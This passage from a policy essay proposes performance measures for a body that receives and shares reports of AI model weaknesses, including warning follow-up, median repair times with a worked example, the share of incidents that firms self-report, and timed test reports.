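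The last row is the best single measure, because warning others is the main thing a shared scheme adds to a firm's own testing. To collect it, the testing body has to ask each recipient of a warning whether it tried the attack, whether the attack worked and what the recipient changed in response. The figure may be low because other firms tested their models and found them safe, so the agency should count those firms separately from firms that never replied.

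To show how quickly firms fix problems, the agency should publish the median repair time across all findings and the share still open. Suppose firms repair six findings in 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 23 days and leave four open. The average repair time is ten days, but that ignores the four open findings. The median across all ten is 19 days, and 40 per cent remain open. The agency should also separate ordinary software flaws, like the ones OpenAI fixed in a day, from weaknesses that force a firm to redesign its safeguards. A repair should count only after the analyst's own variations have failed often enough to meet a limit she set in advance.

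Two other measures would show whether firms are reporting incidents and officials are responding. One is the share of serious incidents that the agency first heard about from the company responsible, rather than from a victim, a journalist or a lawsuit. The remaining share is a minimum estimate of what firms leave out, because some incidents never come to light. The other measure is the share of those who filed reports who received a written technical reply on time. An inspector could check this by filing a few harmless test reports each year, telling the agency's director but not its analysts, and timing the replies.

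The standard should set the measures of the testing body's performance before the first report arrives, because the body will be tempted to choose whichever ones make it look good. In the United States, GAO could check the figures once a year. It should also interview firms that stopped filing after one report, because the figures won't include their complaints.
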